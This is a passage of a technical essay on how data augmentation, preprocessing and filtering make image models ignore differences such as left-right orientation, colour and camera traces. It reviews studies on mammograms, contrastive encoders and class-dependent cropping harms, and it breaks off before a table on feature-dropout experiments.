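# Hidden Invariances: How Training Pipelines Teach Models to Ignore Differences, and How to Find Out Which

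## What it means for a model to ignore a difference

A machine-learning model is invariant to a change in its input when the change doesn't affect what the model computes. Developers often want this. A program that names the animal in a photograph should give the same name when the photograph is darker, tightly cropped or mirrored, and engineers have routine techniques for achieving that. But the same techniques can leave a model unable to respond to differences that change the right answer. So can other steps in the training pipeline, which is the whole process of turning raw data into a finished model. These include steps that hardly anyone regards as teaching a model anything, such as shrinking images to a standard size, lower-casing text or discarding documents that look like junk. Often nobody chose or recorded the insensitivities that result.

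A radiology group at Johns Hopkins ran into a hidden invariance while training neural networks on mammograms. In *Deep-Learning-Based Semantic Labeling for 2D Mammography*, Yi, Lin and colleagues (2019) used 3,034 breast X-rays to train networks for simple clerical jobs, such as telling a left breast from a right one. During training they randomly rotated, cropped and mirrored the images but kept each image's label, a standard practice called augmentation. Mirroring makes a left breast look like a right one, and the left-right network reached an AUC of 0.74. (AUC is the probability that a network ranks a random example of one class above a random example of the other; guessing gives 0.5.) When the group dropped the mirror flips, the AUC rose to 0.93. Mirroring doesn't change the camera view, and a network trained with the same flips to tell the two standard views apart reached an AUC of 1.

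In theory, the damage is easy to explain. The network trained without flips relied on which way the curve of the breast pointed. Mirroring a random half of the films without changing their labels makes each direction about equally common under "left" and "right", so the cue becomes useless. If the two breasts were exact mirror images, the best strategy would be to give each side even odds on every film, for an AUC of 0.5. The network trained with flips had an AUC of 0.74, so some other trace of the side presumably survived. Yi and colleagues call this explanation logical, but say their results do not show why dropping the flips helped.

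The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) introduces left-right flipping as one of the earliest and most widely used augmentations, because it "usually does not change the category of the object". That is true for most tasks, which is why the flips were included.

### Invariance, sensitivity and equivariance

Let x be an input, t a change to it, and f(x) what the model computes from x. The model is invariant to t if

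f(t(x)) = f(x)

for every input x. Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, use this strict sense and point out that other researchers use the word for "not changing very much". Real networks seldom satisfy the equation exactly, which is why researchers have devised numerical scores for how close a model comes. Sensitivity is the opposite property: the change alters what the model computes.

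Equivariance lies between "nothing changes" and "something changes somehow". A model is equivariant if a change to the input produces a matching, predictable change t′ in the result:

f(t(x)) = t′(f(x)).

Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues (2022) give the example of a program that draws boxes around objects in *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*. If the photograph is rotated, the boxes should rotate with it. Invariance is the special case in which t′ does nothing. For the mammogram network, t′ should swap "left" and "right", and a developer can train the network to do that. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Interpretable polar-flow decomposition for torsional nystagmus lateralization in posterior-canal BPPV*, using videos of the eye movements that reveal which ear is causing a patient's vertigo. They mirrored the videos and swapped the left and right labels at the same time,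 because the direction of the movements in left-sided cases mirrors that in right-sided ones.

Picking the right change takes some knowledge of the world, though. In *Counting Fish with Temporal Representations of Sonar Video*, Van Brunt, Kay and colleagues (2025) counted salmon swimming upstream and downstream. When they trained on 481 sonar images, mirroring the whole image raised the counting error from 43.2% to 111.5%. They attribute this to nearly all the fish going upstream (175 against 8 in the validation data), and to fish swimming downstream moving differently from mirrored fish swimming upstream. A modified flip that restored the original direction of travel reduced the error to 39.3%. With about 33,000 machine-labelled images, the plain flip raised the error only from 49.2% to 53.6%.

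In all three definitions, f can stand for either the model's output, meaning the answer it gives, or its representation, the internal numbers it computes on the way. A network often divides into an encoder, which turns the image or text into a representation, and a readout, which turns the representation into an answer. Suppose an encoder reduces a mammogram to one number, +3 for a breast pointing left and −3 for one pointing right, and the readout uses only the size of the number. Mirroring the film flips the sign, so the representation is sensitive (equivariant, in fact), while the answer doesn't change. Kvinge and colleagues prove that an exactly invariant representation always gives an invariant output, but that the converse doesn't hold. This matters when someone reuses the encoder for a new task, because a new readout can still use a difference that only the old readout discarded. The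 0.74 in the mammogram case describes an output, so it doesn't show how much information about the side the representation still held.

Telling good invariance from bad requires a standard of correctness. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, call this standard an oracle, which can be a person or anything else that determines the right answer. A label-keeping change leaves the right answer the same, while a label-changing one alters it. The same operation can do either, depending on the input and the task. In *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, Hofgard gives the example of handwritten digits. Rotating a 6 by half a turn makes it a 9, but a 0 is still a 0 after the same rotation.

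A model has excessive invariance when it ignores a difference that changes the correct label. This is the counterpart of the better-known failure in which a trivial alteration flips a model's answer. Jacobsen and colleagues demonstrate excessive invariance with a toy problem. They trained a network to classify points as lying on one of two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and radius 10, in a 100-dimensional space. The network was 100% accurate, yet they could move any point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the network's prediction, by following a path they had worked out from its internals.

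### Three routes to insensitivity

Data go through a pipeline in a fairly fixed order. A filter selects the examples, preprocessing puts each one into standard form, and training then adjusts the model to do better on an objective, a numerical score of its performance. A difference can be lost at any of these stages, with different results at each.

Preprocessing, the fixed transformation p that every input undergoes before it reaches the model, is the most definite way to make a model ignore a difference. If p(x) = p(x′) for two different inputs x and x′, then f(p(x)) = f(p(x′)) for any model f, and no amount of training can recover the difference. Sometimes this is intentional. Yi and colleagues cropped the side markers off their films so that the network could not simply read the letter. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*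 mirrored every photograph of a right eye to resemble a left one, because which eye it was did not matter for identifying the patient's sex.

That step merges a right-eye photograph only with its exact mirror image, and real left and right eyes are not exact mirror images of each other. In *Asymmetry between right and left optical coherence tomography images*, a study of a different kind of retinal scan, a network still separated right eyes from left with an AUC of 0.902 after the researchers had mirrored one side's horizontal scans. So a step meant to erase a difference may only reduce it. One can check for an exact merger without a model by running p on both inputs and comparing the outputs.

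If training rewards a model for giving the same answer to a photograph and its mirror image, the model will tend to ignore mirroring. Contrastive learning encourages this directly in the representation by training an encoder to represent altered copies of one image similarly and different images dissimilarly. Kvinge and colleagues compared four ready-made image models and found that mirroring clearly affected SimCLR's representation the least. SimCLR was the only one of the four trained this way with reflections among the alterations. But augmentation does not guarantee invariance. Lyle and colleagues observe that it lowers the average error over altered copies, and that a function can do well on this average without being invariant. Adding mirror flips can also make little difference. *MOO* (2026), a dataset for recognising individual cattle, compares networks trained on one flank with and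 without flips and reports nearly identical results.

Developers sometimes consider beforehand whether a flip would hide a difference that matters, and say so. *GUMP-Net* (2026), which outlines the bones in pelvic images, omits horizontal flips because the left and right hips are almost symmetric and the network might confuse them, but it keeps the flips for ankle images. The problem is at least as easy to miss. In *SIGMA*, Zhuang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to mark which part of a picture an editing program had altered, given the picture before and after and the written instruction. Their pipeline mirrored pictures at random but left the instruction unchanged, so "the cup on the left" now referred to the wrong side. They later found side-specific wording in 5.728% of the samples, so with half the samples flipped, about 2.864% had an instruction that contradicted the pictures.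 Retraining without those flips raised the average F1 (here a score of agreement with human markings that counts both misses and false alarms) from 77.35% to 78.66% on one collection of pictures and from 72.05% to 72.62% on another. These gains are small, as one would expect from so few affected samples, and the original score of 77.35% would probably not have led anyone to suspect the fault.

A data filter, the rule that decides which examples enter training, removes the examples from which the model could have learned a difference. It exerts no pressure of either kind, and we can't predict how the model will treat that difference. This is ignorance rather than invariance, because the model's outputs may still change with the difference.

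In *Understanding the Role of Invariance in Transfer Learning*, Speicher, Nanda and Gummadi (2024) isolate the contrast, though without running a filter. They pasted pictures of ten objects at random onto small photographs from ten classes. They trained networks on different combinations, froze the representations, and retrained only a final layer to answer a new question. They also measured how far a representation moves when one ingredient of the image changes, as a fraction of the typical distance between the representations of two random images.

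One network learned to name objects pasted onto irrelevant background photographs, and it became invariant to those backgrounds. Swapping the background moved its representation by 0.13, and a new final layer could name the background's class only 13% of the time, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A second network learned the same objects on plain black, so its training included no background photographs. Swapping the background moved its representation by 1.00, as far as swapping everything, yet a new final layer named the background's class only 28% of the time. This network was extremely sensitive to backgrounds, but the new layer could recover little about their class from its representation.

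The experiment also ran the other way round. A network trained on plain photographs, without pasted objects, later supported 56% accuracy at naming those objects, compared with 15% for a network trained with them as clutter. Training with the objects as clutter left the network with less usable information about them than training without them.

A filter that removes every trace of a feature will often leave a model whose behaviour on that feature is arbitrary. The model may happen to give constant answers, which looks like invariance from outside. Kvinge and colleagues found an extreme case in untrained networks with random weights, whose answers changed less under rotation than those of trained networks even though their representations changed more. But a filter can also produce real invariance if it removes only the examples in which the feature affected the answer and keeps those in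 which it was incidental. Training on what remains then rewards ignoring the feature. This may not take many examples, since Speicher and colleagues found that networks became markedly more invariant to irrelevant objects even when only a few of the training images contained any.

### One hundred mirrored photographs

Suppose a tester mirrors 100 photographs, asks a model the same question about each original and its mirror image, and gets the same answer for 97 of the pairs. That 97% is misleading as a robustness score, because mirroring changes the correct answer to 40 of the questions, such as "which side of the plate is the cup on?" The model gave the same answer both times on 38 of those 40, so at least one answer in each of those 38 pairs must be wrong. On the other 60 pairs, where the answer should have stayed the same, it did so 59 times.

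The arithmetic is worse than it first appears. Only three answers changed in the whole test, so even if all three had fallen among the 40, at least 37 label-changing photographs would have gone wrong. With this mix of questions a score of 97% is proof of failure, and a flawless model would score 60%. A score of 60% would not be reassuring either:

| Model | Same answer on 60 label-keeping photos | Same answer on 40 label-changing photos | Overall |
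|---|---|---|---|
| The model in the test | 59 | 38 | 97% |
| One fixed answer to everything | 60 | 40 | 100% |
| Correct throughout | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| Unsteady on the 60, stuck on the 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% |

The last two rows can't be distinguished by a single rate. A test, or a written requirement that a model be "robust to mirroring", has to include both label-keeping and label-changing edits and score them separately. The test also has to check whether the answers are correct, since a model that swaps "left" and "right" changes its answer with every flip but is always wrong.

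Real models fail in this way. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?*, put 383 left-or-right questions to five openly available models that answer questions about images. The models gave the same answer to a photograph and its mirror image on 6.3% to 46.0% of the questions. The worst of them, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, answered 73.1% of the original questions correctly, but it was right about both the photograph and its mirror image on only 186 of the 383. It also leaned heavily towards "left". When the researchers removed the horizontal position information from its image encoder, it answered "left" 99.2% of the time, which made it almost perfectly invariant to mirroring but only as accurate as a coin toss.

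Views differ on where an auditor should look for such failures. One is that the augmentations and the training objective largely determine what a model will ignore, and an auditor can read them before running anything. Another is that the data and the task determine it, because a network drops whatever its examples make irrelevant, and the same flip that ruins a left-right classifier is harmless to a classifier of camera views. A third is that only examining the finished model can reveal what it ignores, since networks ignore differences that no one would have suspected from their training recipe or data.

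## The case that augmentations decide what a model ignores

A training recipe usually lists its augmentations in a few lines of code. *Rethinking the Augmentation Module in Contrastive Learning* (Zhang and Ma, 2022) lists those that most contrastive image encoders of the time shared: random cropping and resizing, mirroring, colour changes, conversion to grey, and blurring. A reader can guess from this list, without running the model, that such an encoder may be poor at telling left from right and may confuse flowers that differ only in colour. On this view, the mammogram failure was predictable, since the recipe contained mirror flips and the task was to tell left from right. The insensitivity stayed hidden because nobody had considered those two facts together.

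The reason to think augmentations decide what a model ignores is that the training objective rewards the model for treating altered copies of an example alike. Supervised and contrastive objectives do this differently, and an augmentation that is nearly harmless under one can be destructive under the other.

### What the two objectives reward

Supervised training with augmentation looks for the parameters θ that minimise

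L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ Eₜ[ ℓ( f_θ(t(xᵢ)), yᵢ ) ].

Here xᵢ is the i-th of N training examples, yᵢ is its label, and f_θ is the network with its current parameters. The alteration t is chosen at random and might be a crop or a shift in colour, and Eₜ is the average over all the alterations that training might draw. The loss ℓ measures how far the network's answer is from the label. The label does not depend on t, so an altered example keeps its original label however much the alteration changes the picture.

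Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun prove in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022) that if some alterations change the right answer, a network flexible enough to fit every altered example exactly must be wrong on some inputs after training. This is because it has fitted wrong labels.

Contrastive training has no labels. It makes two randomly altered copies of each photograph and asks the encoder to match them. In the form that Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, use, the loss for one copy is

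L_q = −log [ exp(q·k⁺/τ) / ( exp(q·k⁺/τ) + Σ exp(q·k⁻/τ) ) ].

The vector q represents one copy, k⁺ the other copy of the same photograph, and each k⁻ a different photograph. All have length 1, so the dot product q·k is 1 when two representations are identical and 0 when they are orthogonal. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss approaches zero when q is much closer to k⁺ than to any k⁻, so training pulls the representations of the two copies together and pushes those of other photographs away.

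Now suppose that colour alone determines the label. Red cars are one class and yellow cars the other, in equal numbers, and the cars in the two classes are otherwise alike. Training turns a random 20% of the images grey and keeps their labels. The best a supervised model can do is read the colour when there is one and guess when there isn't, so it scores

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

on the altered data, and 100% on ordinary colour photographs. A model that ignored colour would score 50% on both. So the supervised objective heavily penalises ignoring colour, even though the recipe includes a step that removes it.

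This depends on the augmentation hiding the cue rather than contradicting it. Suppose training instead repaints red cars yellow and yellow cars red. If it repaints 20% of them, reading the colour still gives the right label 80% of the time and remains the best policy. At 50%, colour gives no information about the label and the model can only guess. The mirror flips in the mammogram study contradicted the cue in this way on half the films.

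A contrastive objective does not reward an encoder for treating red and yellow as important. If each copy of an image independently has a 20% chance of turning grey, 32% of the pairs (2 × 0.8 × 0.2) have one coloured copy and one grey one, and the objective rewards the encoder for representing the two identically.

A toy calculation shows roughly how large that reward is. Suppose colour and "everything else" contribute equally to the representation of a coloured image, a grey image has nothing in the colour part, and "everything else" already separates the photographs completely. With a coloured q, a grey k⁺, two other photographs (one red, one yellow) and τ = 0.2, the loss is 0.31 for an encoder that uses colour and 0.01 for one that drops it. Even when both copies keep their colour, the encoder that uses colour has a higher loss, 0.08 against 0.01, because it represents different red cars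 as similar.

The encoder is pushed to drop colour only if it can tell photographs apart in other ways. If the cars were identical except for their paint, it would have to keep the colour. But photographs nearly always differ in layout, background and texture. Real recipes also alter colour more often than the example does. Xiao and colleagues changed the colours of each copy with probability 0.8 and turned it grey with probability 0.2. If those draws are independent, both copies keep their original colours in (0.2 × 0.8)² ≈ 2.6% of pairs.

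Developers have a good reason to vary colour during training. In one of Xiao and colleagues' comparisons, leaving colour changes off one of the two copies made the matching task too easy, and accuracy at recognising objects fell from 81.0% to 74.9%. The encoder can use colour as a shortcut for matching copies, and training has to block that shortcut if the encoder is to learn about shapes.

However, the contrastive loss usually applies to the output of a small extra network on top of the encoder, and developers throw this network away after training. Zhang and Ma relay the conjecture that the extra network discards some of the information, so the encoder keeps more than the formula suggests. The formula is therefore a better guide to what an encoder is pushed to discard than to how much information it keeps.

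### Leaving out one invariance at a time

Xiao and colleagues tested the prediction in 2020, on networks that are now old. They trained encoders on about 125,000 photographs from 100 categories, using a contrastive method called MoCo. They then froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier on its representations to identify which of four orientations an image was in. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The classifier was right 61.1% of the time with the usual augmentations, but only 43.3% when they added random rotation. Accuracy at naming the object also fell slightly, from 81.0% to 79.4%.

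In a variant of this experiment, Xiao and colleagues rotated both copies of a photograph by the same angle, so the two never differed in rotation. The formula therefore gives the encoder no reward for ignoring rotation. If anything, it rewards encoding the angle, because other photographs usually have a different one. Yet accuracy on the rotation task rose only to 45.5%, and object accuracy fell further, to 78.1%. Xiao and colleagues conclude that adjusting the distribution of input images doesn't easily undo the loss. The result also suggests that the pairing of copies doesn't explain all of it.

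Their remedy was to change what counts as a match. They gave the encoder several output branches. One learned to ignore every alteration, while each of the others learned to ignore all but one. In the colour branch, for example, two copies of a photograph counted as a match if they had the same colour change but differed in the other alterations, and as a mismatch if their colour changes differed. The encoder had to retain colour to tell matches from mismatches. With a rotation branch, accuracy on the four-way rotation task rose to 65.2%, higher than before rotation was added to training, and object accuracy was 80.2%.

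They also trained one encoder with branches for colour, rotation and texture (the texture alteration repaints an image's surfaces), and then varied which branches a new classifier could use. The figures are percentages correct:

| Branches available to the classifier | 100 object categories | 1,010 species | Flowers, 5 examples of each | Corrupted photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant to all three alterations | 78.5 | 38.5 | 68.6 | 48.0 |
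| Plus the colour-sensitive branch | 79.7 | 42.9 | 69.1 | 47.1 |
| Plus the rotation-sensitive branch | 81.5 | 41.4 | 70.5 | 52.6 |
| Plus the texture-sensitive branch | 80.3 | 43.0 | 70.4 | 44.1 |
| Plus all three | 82.2 | 45.9 | 71.0 | 48.0 |

Species identification improved most, which makes sense when two birds or dragonflies differ mainly in colour or pattern. Sensitivity to texture lowered accuracy on photographs degraded with noise, blur or simulated weather, because the classifier relied on fine detail that the corruption had spoiled. Some of the gains may come from the extra numbers that each added branch gives the classifier. In a closer comparison, Xiao and colleagues trained plain MoCo and the branched version with the same three alterations and used only the shared part of the branched encoder. Branching then raised species accuracy from 39.5% to 41.7%, left flower accuracy at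 72.1%, and lowered accuracy on corrupted photographs from 47.4% to 45.4%.

So an augmentation can help with one later task and hurt another. Zhang and Ma found that colour changes during training help with most ImageNet categories but hurt the recognition of flowers, while rotation does the reverse. ImageNet is the collection of photographs, in 1,000 categories, on which researchers have tuned most of these recipes. Someone who uses a ready-made encoder for a task involving flowers therefore inherits augmentations that its developers chose to suit ImageNet. They can see this from the list of augmentations, but only if they know what the new task requires.

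### Camera and compression traces

Developers think about colour and rotation when they write a recipe. A harder test for this view is a difference that nobody was thinking about, such as which camera took a picture or how strongly it was compressed. People can rarely see the traces these differences leave.

Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, tested 47 ready-made image encoders for traces of how an image was processed and which camera took it. They froze each encoder and trained a linear classifier to recover this information from its representations. The traces were strongest in encoders trained to match pictures to captions, such as OpenAI's CLIP. With some of these, the classifier could identify which of six JPEG compression settings an image had with more than 80% accuracy. Encoders trained on images alone, such as Meta's DINOv2,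 generally retained the least information about processing. To test for camera traces, they masked 95% of each photograph so that the classifier couldn't rely on the subject. With every caption-trained encoder, the classifier still identified the camera's maker more than 20% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing among nine makers.

These traces affect which images the encoders treat as similar. Ramos and colleagues photographed 730 objects and scenes twice, usually with a smartphone and an older digital camera, and used one photograph to search for the other. An encoder that was almost perfect at this could fall below 85% when the other photographs in the collection came from the same type of camera as the query. It ranked a photograph of a different subject above the correct, near-identical match because the different subject had been photographed with the same type of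 camera as the query.

Ramos and colleagues attribute this to the training recipe. DINOv2 and its relatives learn from heavily altered copies of images. In CLIP-type training, k⁺ represents a caption rather than a second altered copy, and developers normally alter the images very little. To test this explanation, Ramos and colleagues trained a CLIP-type model on about 15 million captioned images with and without DINOv2's colour augmentations, which are colour changes, random greying and random blurring. They trained both from scratch and from an already trained model. With the augmentations, a classifier was much worse at recovering compression, sharpening and resizing, and these interfered much less with recognising objects. The augmentations had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect on camera traces.

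This is some of the best evidence for the view, because the group changed only the augmentations and kept the rest of the training recipe the same. It also shows that an auditor can't rely on matching words in a recipe. JPEG compression isn't one of the three added augmentations, so an auditor would have to work out that blurring, for instance, destroys the fine pixel patterns where compression leaves traces.

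The inference is less safe in the other direction, because training a model without colour changes or blurring doesn't guarantee that it will be sensitive to fine detail. Google's SigLIP is also a caption-trained encoder whose developers used no heavy augmentation, yet it retains less information than similar encoders about some attributes, including JPEG compression. Ramos and colleagues report this themselves and say they can't identify the cause.

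The same researchers returned to the question in Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Shortcuts*, this time with a supervised network. The standard recipe for this network, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, already includes a set of random alterations. Removing any one of them usually made the network more sensitive to traces. Adding blur reduced its sensitivity to processing but had little effect on camera traces. Adding colour changes, greying and blur together reduced both. The two middle columns below give the percentage of cases in which a linear classifier recovered the fact in question:

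| Fact to recover | Standard recipe | With augmentations added | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG setting (6 options) | 37.3 | 30.7 | 16.7 |
| Amount of resizing (3 options) | 63.4 | 53.1 | 33.3 |
| Camera maker (9 options) | 23.8 | 21.4 | 11.1 |
| Aperture (17 options) | 11.9 | 11.1 | 5.9 |

All the facts remained recoverable at well above chance, and the camera figures barely changed. Behaviour changed more. To measure interference from compression, Stojnić and colleagues compared two searches for the images most similar to a test image. In one, only images of the correct class had the test image's compression setting, and in the other, only images of the wrong classes had it. The gap in accuracy between the two searches fell from 2.7 points to 1.4. The corresponding gap for resizing fell from 4.2 to 1.8, and a similar measure for camera type from 3.5 to 1.6. Ordinary object accuracy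 also fell, from 78.2% to 77.3%.

Stojnić and colleagues nevertheless attribute the traces to the training data, where some subjects tend to be photographed with certain cameras or saved with certain compression settings. In their account, the data make the model sensitive to these differences, and augmentation suppresses that sensitivity.

They also suggest why DINOv2 and similar encoders keep some traces despite heavy augmentation. The contrastive formula favours whatever two copies of a photograph share and other images lack. Both copies come from the same camera, and most other photographs come from different ones, so any trace that survives the alterations helps to match the copies. An auditor can therefore use the list of augmentations to predict which differences are likely to fade, because the recipe varies them between copies, and which may become more prominent than intended, because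 the recipe leaves them alone.

### Classes that lose while the average rises

Developers usually choose augmentations by their effect on average accuracy, but an average can hide large losses. Balestriero and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with a very common augmentation, the random resized crop, which cuts out a random part of a photograph and enlarges it to full size. They varied the smallest share of the photograph that a crop may keep, from 100% (no cropping) to the standard 8%, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

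Average accuracy rose as the crops became more severe, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Average accuracy was 77.14% with the standard setting and would have been 79.37% if each class had used its own best setting.

The harm also carried over to other tasks. The group froze the encoders and trained a new final layer to recognise 10,000 species. Accuracy on one species was 30% if the encoder's original training had included random crops, and 70% if it had not. Someone building a species classifier this way could inherit the problem without ever using random crops themselves.

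Balestriero and colleagues attribute much of this to augmentations that preserve the label for some classes but not others. They showed cropped photographs to six ready-made networks. Some classes remained recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others started to become unrecognisable at around 50%. The networks largely agreed on which classes remained recognisable. Cropping every class by the same rule therefore gives some classes plenty of usable examples, but leaves others with many pictures that no longer show the labelled object.

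Balestriero and colleagues tried the fix this explanation suggests, which is to stop cropping the classes that suffer. Accuracy on those classes still fell as fast as before while the other classes were cropped. They concluded that augmenting most of the classes was enough to bias the network against the rest.

*Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) disputes both the size of the damage and this explanation of why the remedy failed. It describes the earlier finding as losses of up to 20% on individual ImageNet classes, and argues that faults in ImageNet's labels exaggerate them. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, but many photographs have several valid ones. For example, an academic gown often appears with a mortarboard, and "sunglass" and "sunglasses" are separate classes. If stronger cropping makes a network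 switch from one valid answer to another, its score on the first class falls even though it has made no mistake.

They repeated the experiment and scored the networks against a later set of labels, in which human annotators had marked every plausible answer. They then measured how much accuracy each class lost between its best crop setting and the standard one. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 with the original labels to 37 with the new ones, and none of the 37 lost more than 11. The average drop across the 50 most affected classes shrank from 5 points to 1. The barn spider class, the most striking case in the original study, did best under the strongest cropping.

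ImageNet's standard test set has only 50 photographs per class, so a drop of 4 points is only two photographs. Each class is also compared with its own best setting, so a drop can never be negative, and chance will make some classes look harmed. Still, these problems affect both sets of labels, and the large difference between 83 and 37 supports the conclusion that imperfect labels caused many of the reported losses.

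Faulty labels may also explain some of the remaining losses, but not all of them. Kirichenko and colleagues sorted the confusions behind the worst-hit classes by type. About 53% were between closely related things, such as a violin and a cello or a frying pan and a wok. Another 21% were between objects that often appear together, and 16% were between labels that mean practically the same thing. The last 10% were between unrelated things that look alike up close, such as a bath towel and a pillow.

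Cropping can teach a network to ignore a difference that matters, so that it confuses objects that appear together. A crop from a picture labelled "academic gown" may contain only the mortarboard but keep the label. The network learns that the gown's absence makes no difference, so it tends to answer "academic gown" when shown a mortarboard alone. In the supervised objective, the crop is an alteration t that changes the right answer but leaves yᵢ unchanged.

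It also explains why sparing the harmed classes didn't help. A close crop of a car may show little except a wheel. Training on such crops labelled "car" leads the network to call wheels cars, so crops from "car" lower accuracy on "wheel". Kirichenko and colleagues therefore looked for classes that the network had begun to predict too often under strong cropping, and used milder crops for those. Changing the crops for 50 of the 1,000 classes raised average accuracy on the worst-hit classes from 53.93% to 56.34%, while overall accuracy fell from 76.79% to 76.68%. When they reran the earlier method of sparing the harmed classes, accuracy on the worst-hit classes fell to 43.02%.

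This is a partial repair. Mild crops for every class gave 59.11% on the same worst-hit classes, although overall accuracy fell to 74.65%. But the better targeting still shows that the augmentation caused much of the remaining harm, and that someone could have predicted the pattern of harm from what a crop does to a picture of a car.

Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, found the same unevenness in three collections of much smaller images. On Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing, accuracy on sandals rose until the crops were 36% shorter on each side, where it reached 99.4%. Accuracy on coats began to fall from 86% when the crops were only 10% shorter, and was close to zero at 43%. These figures probably overstate the harm from ordinary augmentation, because Angelakis and Rass cropped every training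 image to the same reduced size, so a network trained at the 43% setting was never shown a complete coat. The usual recipe draws crop sizes at random and includes nearly whole pictures.

They also tried a Swin transformer, a network that processes an image in patches, on the clothing pictures. The uneven losses appeared later than in ResNet-50. The rapid decline for coats began at a reduction of 30% instead of 23%, and for dresses at 47% instead of 40%. Balestriero and colleagues had also found differences between architectures on ImageNet. By a statistical test at the 99% confidence level, 2.6% of classes failed to benefit from random crops in ResNet-50, 0.7% in a vision transformer, and none in ConvNeXt-Tiny. So an auditor who knows that a recipe includes severe crops knows which confusions to look for, but must also know the network to say how bad they'll be.

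Other augmentations also affect classes unevenly. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines this for methods that combine two training images into one. Kirichenko and colleagues found that one such method, mixup, can worsen confusions between related classes. They also found that random colour changes tend to affect pairs of classes that differ in colour or texture, as one would expect from the training recipe.

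Weight decay is harder to fit into this view. It is a standard penalty on large parameter values and contains no information about images or which differences matter. Yet Balestriero and colleagues found that it, too, raised accuracy on some classes and lowered it on others. In the same statistical test, 15.3% of classes did not benefit from weight decay in ResNet-50, and 63.9% did not in ConvNeXt-Tiny.

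Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, argue that uneven losses are a general result of maximising average accuracy, since gains on many classes can outweigh losses on a few. Their alternative gives more weight to the classes doing worst at each point in training, while keeping some weight on the rest. Across six datasets it spread accuracy more evenly with little loss of average accuracy, and it works with or without augmentation. If they are right, some of the classes on which a model loses accuracy won't correspond to any augmentation in its list. An auditor can't work out from the weight decay setting, for example, whether to check the spider classes or the gown classes.

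## The case that the data and the task decide it

On the rival view, models become invariant mostly by learning to ignore what varies in the data without changing the label. Photographs of dogs differ in lighting, colour, pose and background even before augmentation. A network that must label them all "dog" does better if it ignores those differences, but it has no such reason to ignore what distinguishes dogs from wolves. On this view, augmentation either adds a little to the invariance or helps for some other reason, so an auditor should examine the dataset and its labels before the list of augmentations.

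### Invariance without augmentation

Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, make this case most directly. They took two kinds of network, a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, and compared untrained copies with copies trained on ImageNet, with and without the standard random resized crops and mirror flips. They then altered photographs by increasing amounts and calculated

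Inv = [ b − d( f(x), f(t(x)) ) ] / b.

d is the distance between the representations of a photograph and its altered copy, and b is the distance between the representations of two unrelated photographs. A score of 1 means that the alteration doesn't move the representation, and a score of 0 means that the alteration moves the representation as far as switching to another photograph would.

Training made the networks more invariant to shifts in position and to changes in appearance, such as brightness. Crop and flip augmentations don't change brightness, so they probably didn't cause the invariance to it. Adding the augmentations barely increased invariance to scale, even though random resized cropping varies scale. It also had no consistent effect on invariance to most other changes. Training even made the networks less invariant to rotation and shear.

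Shifts in position were the exception, since augmentation did slightly increase invariance to them. Shifts also accounted for most of the gain in accuracy. ResNet-18 scored 63.5% without augmentation, 69.1% with random shifts alone, and 70.1% with random resized crops.

Bouchacourt and colleagues then asked whether the learned invariances match the ways ImageNet photographs differ. They took pairs of photographs from the same class, altered one, and checked whether a network represented the two as more similar than before. If brightening one photograph of a beach brings it closer to another, brightness is probably one of the ways beach photographs vary. No single alteration worked for every class: the best one overall raised similarity by 0.02%, while choosing the best one for each class raised it by 3.36%. Of these best alterations, 78% changed appearance and 22% changed geometry. Rotation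 ranked first for textile-like classes such as velvet and wool, which makes sense because fabric has no right way up. Alterations to which training had made the networks more invariant were also much more likely to rank among a class's top five.

This match is the main evidence that invariance follows the data, but it is indirect. The group never changed the dataset, and they judged similarity with a trained network, so their list of how ImageNet varies depends partly on what that network had learned. The pasted-objects experiment by Speicher and colleagues is more direct because it changed the pictures and labels, and the networks' invariances changed with them. Crops and flips are also mild augmentations, so the small effect of augmentation here may not carry over to the heavy colour changes used in contrastive training.

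Augmentation has a larger effect when it uses the same changes as the test. *SEIS* (2026) compares classifiers trained with and without affine changes, which include shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and tests them on the same kinds of change. The invariance score at the deepest layer was about 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28, about two thirds as high, without it. The architecture may account for some of the invariance that appears without augmentation.

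### Augmentations that destroy the label and still help

If augmentation doesn't contribute much invariance, it must improve accuracy in some other way. Tamkin, Glasgow and colleagues (2022) argue in *Feature Dropout* that common practice makes little sense if the purpose is to specify what a model should ignore. Recognising birds requires colour and judging the time of day requires brightness, yet standard contrastive recipes alter both. Developers who wanted an encoder to ignore hue could convert every image to grey, but they rarely do. Exact invariance to brightening would also make an encoder useless, because repeated brightening eventually turns any photograph white, so the encoder would have to represent all photographs identically.

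They propose instead that augmentation works by sometimes hiding the easiest feature, much as changing colours stops an encoder from using colour as a shortcut.

To test this, they overlaid shapes, digits or letters on small photographs from ten classes. They trained a second network, a "viewmaker", to alter the pictures so that matching became as hard as possible, within a limit on the total change. The viewmaker learned to scribble over the digits, often making them unreadable. They then froze the encoder and trained linear classifiers to name either the photograph's subject or the overlay. The figures are percentages correct:

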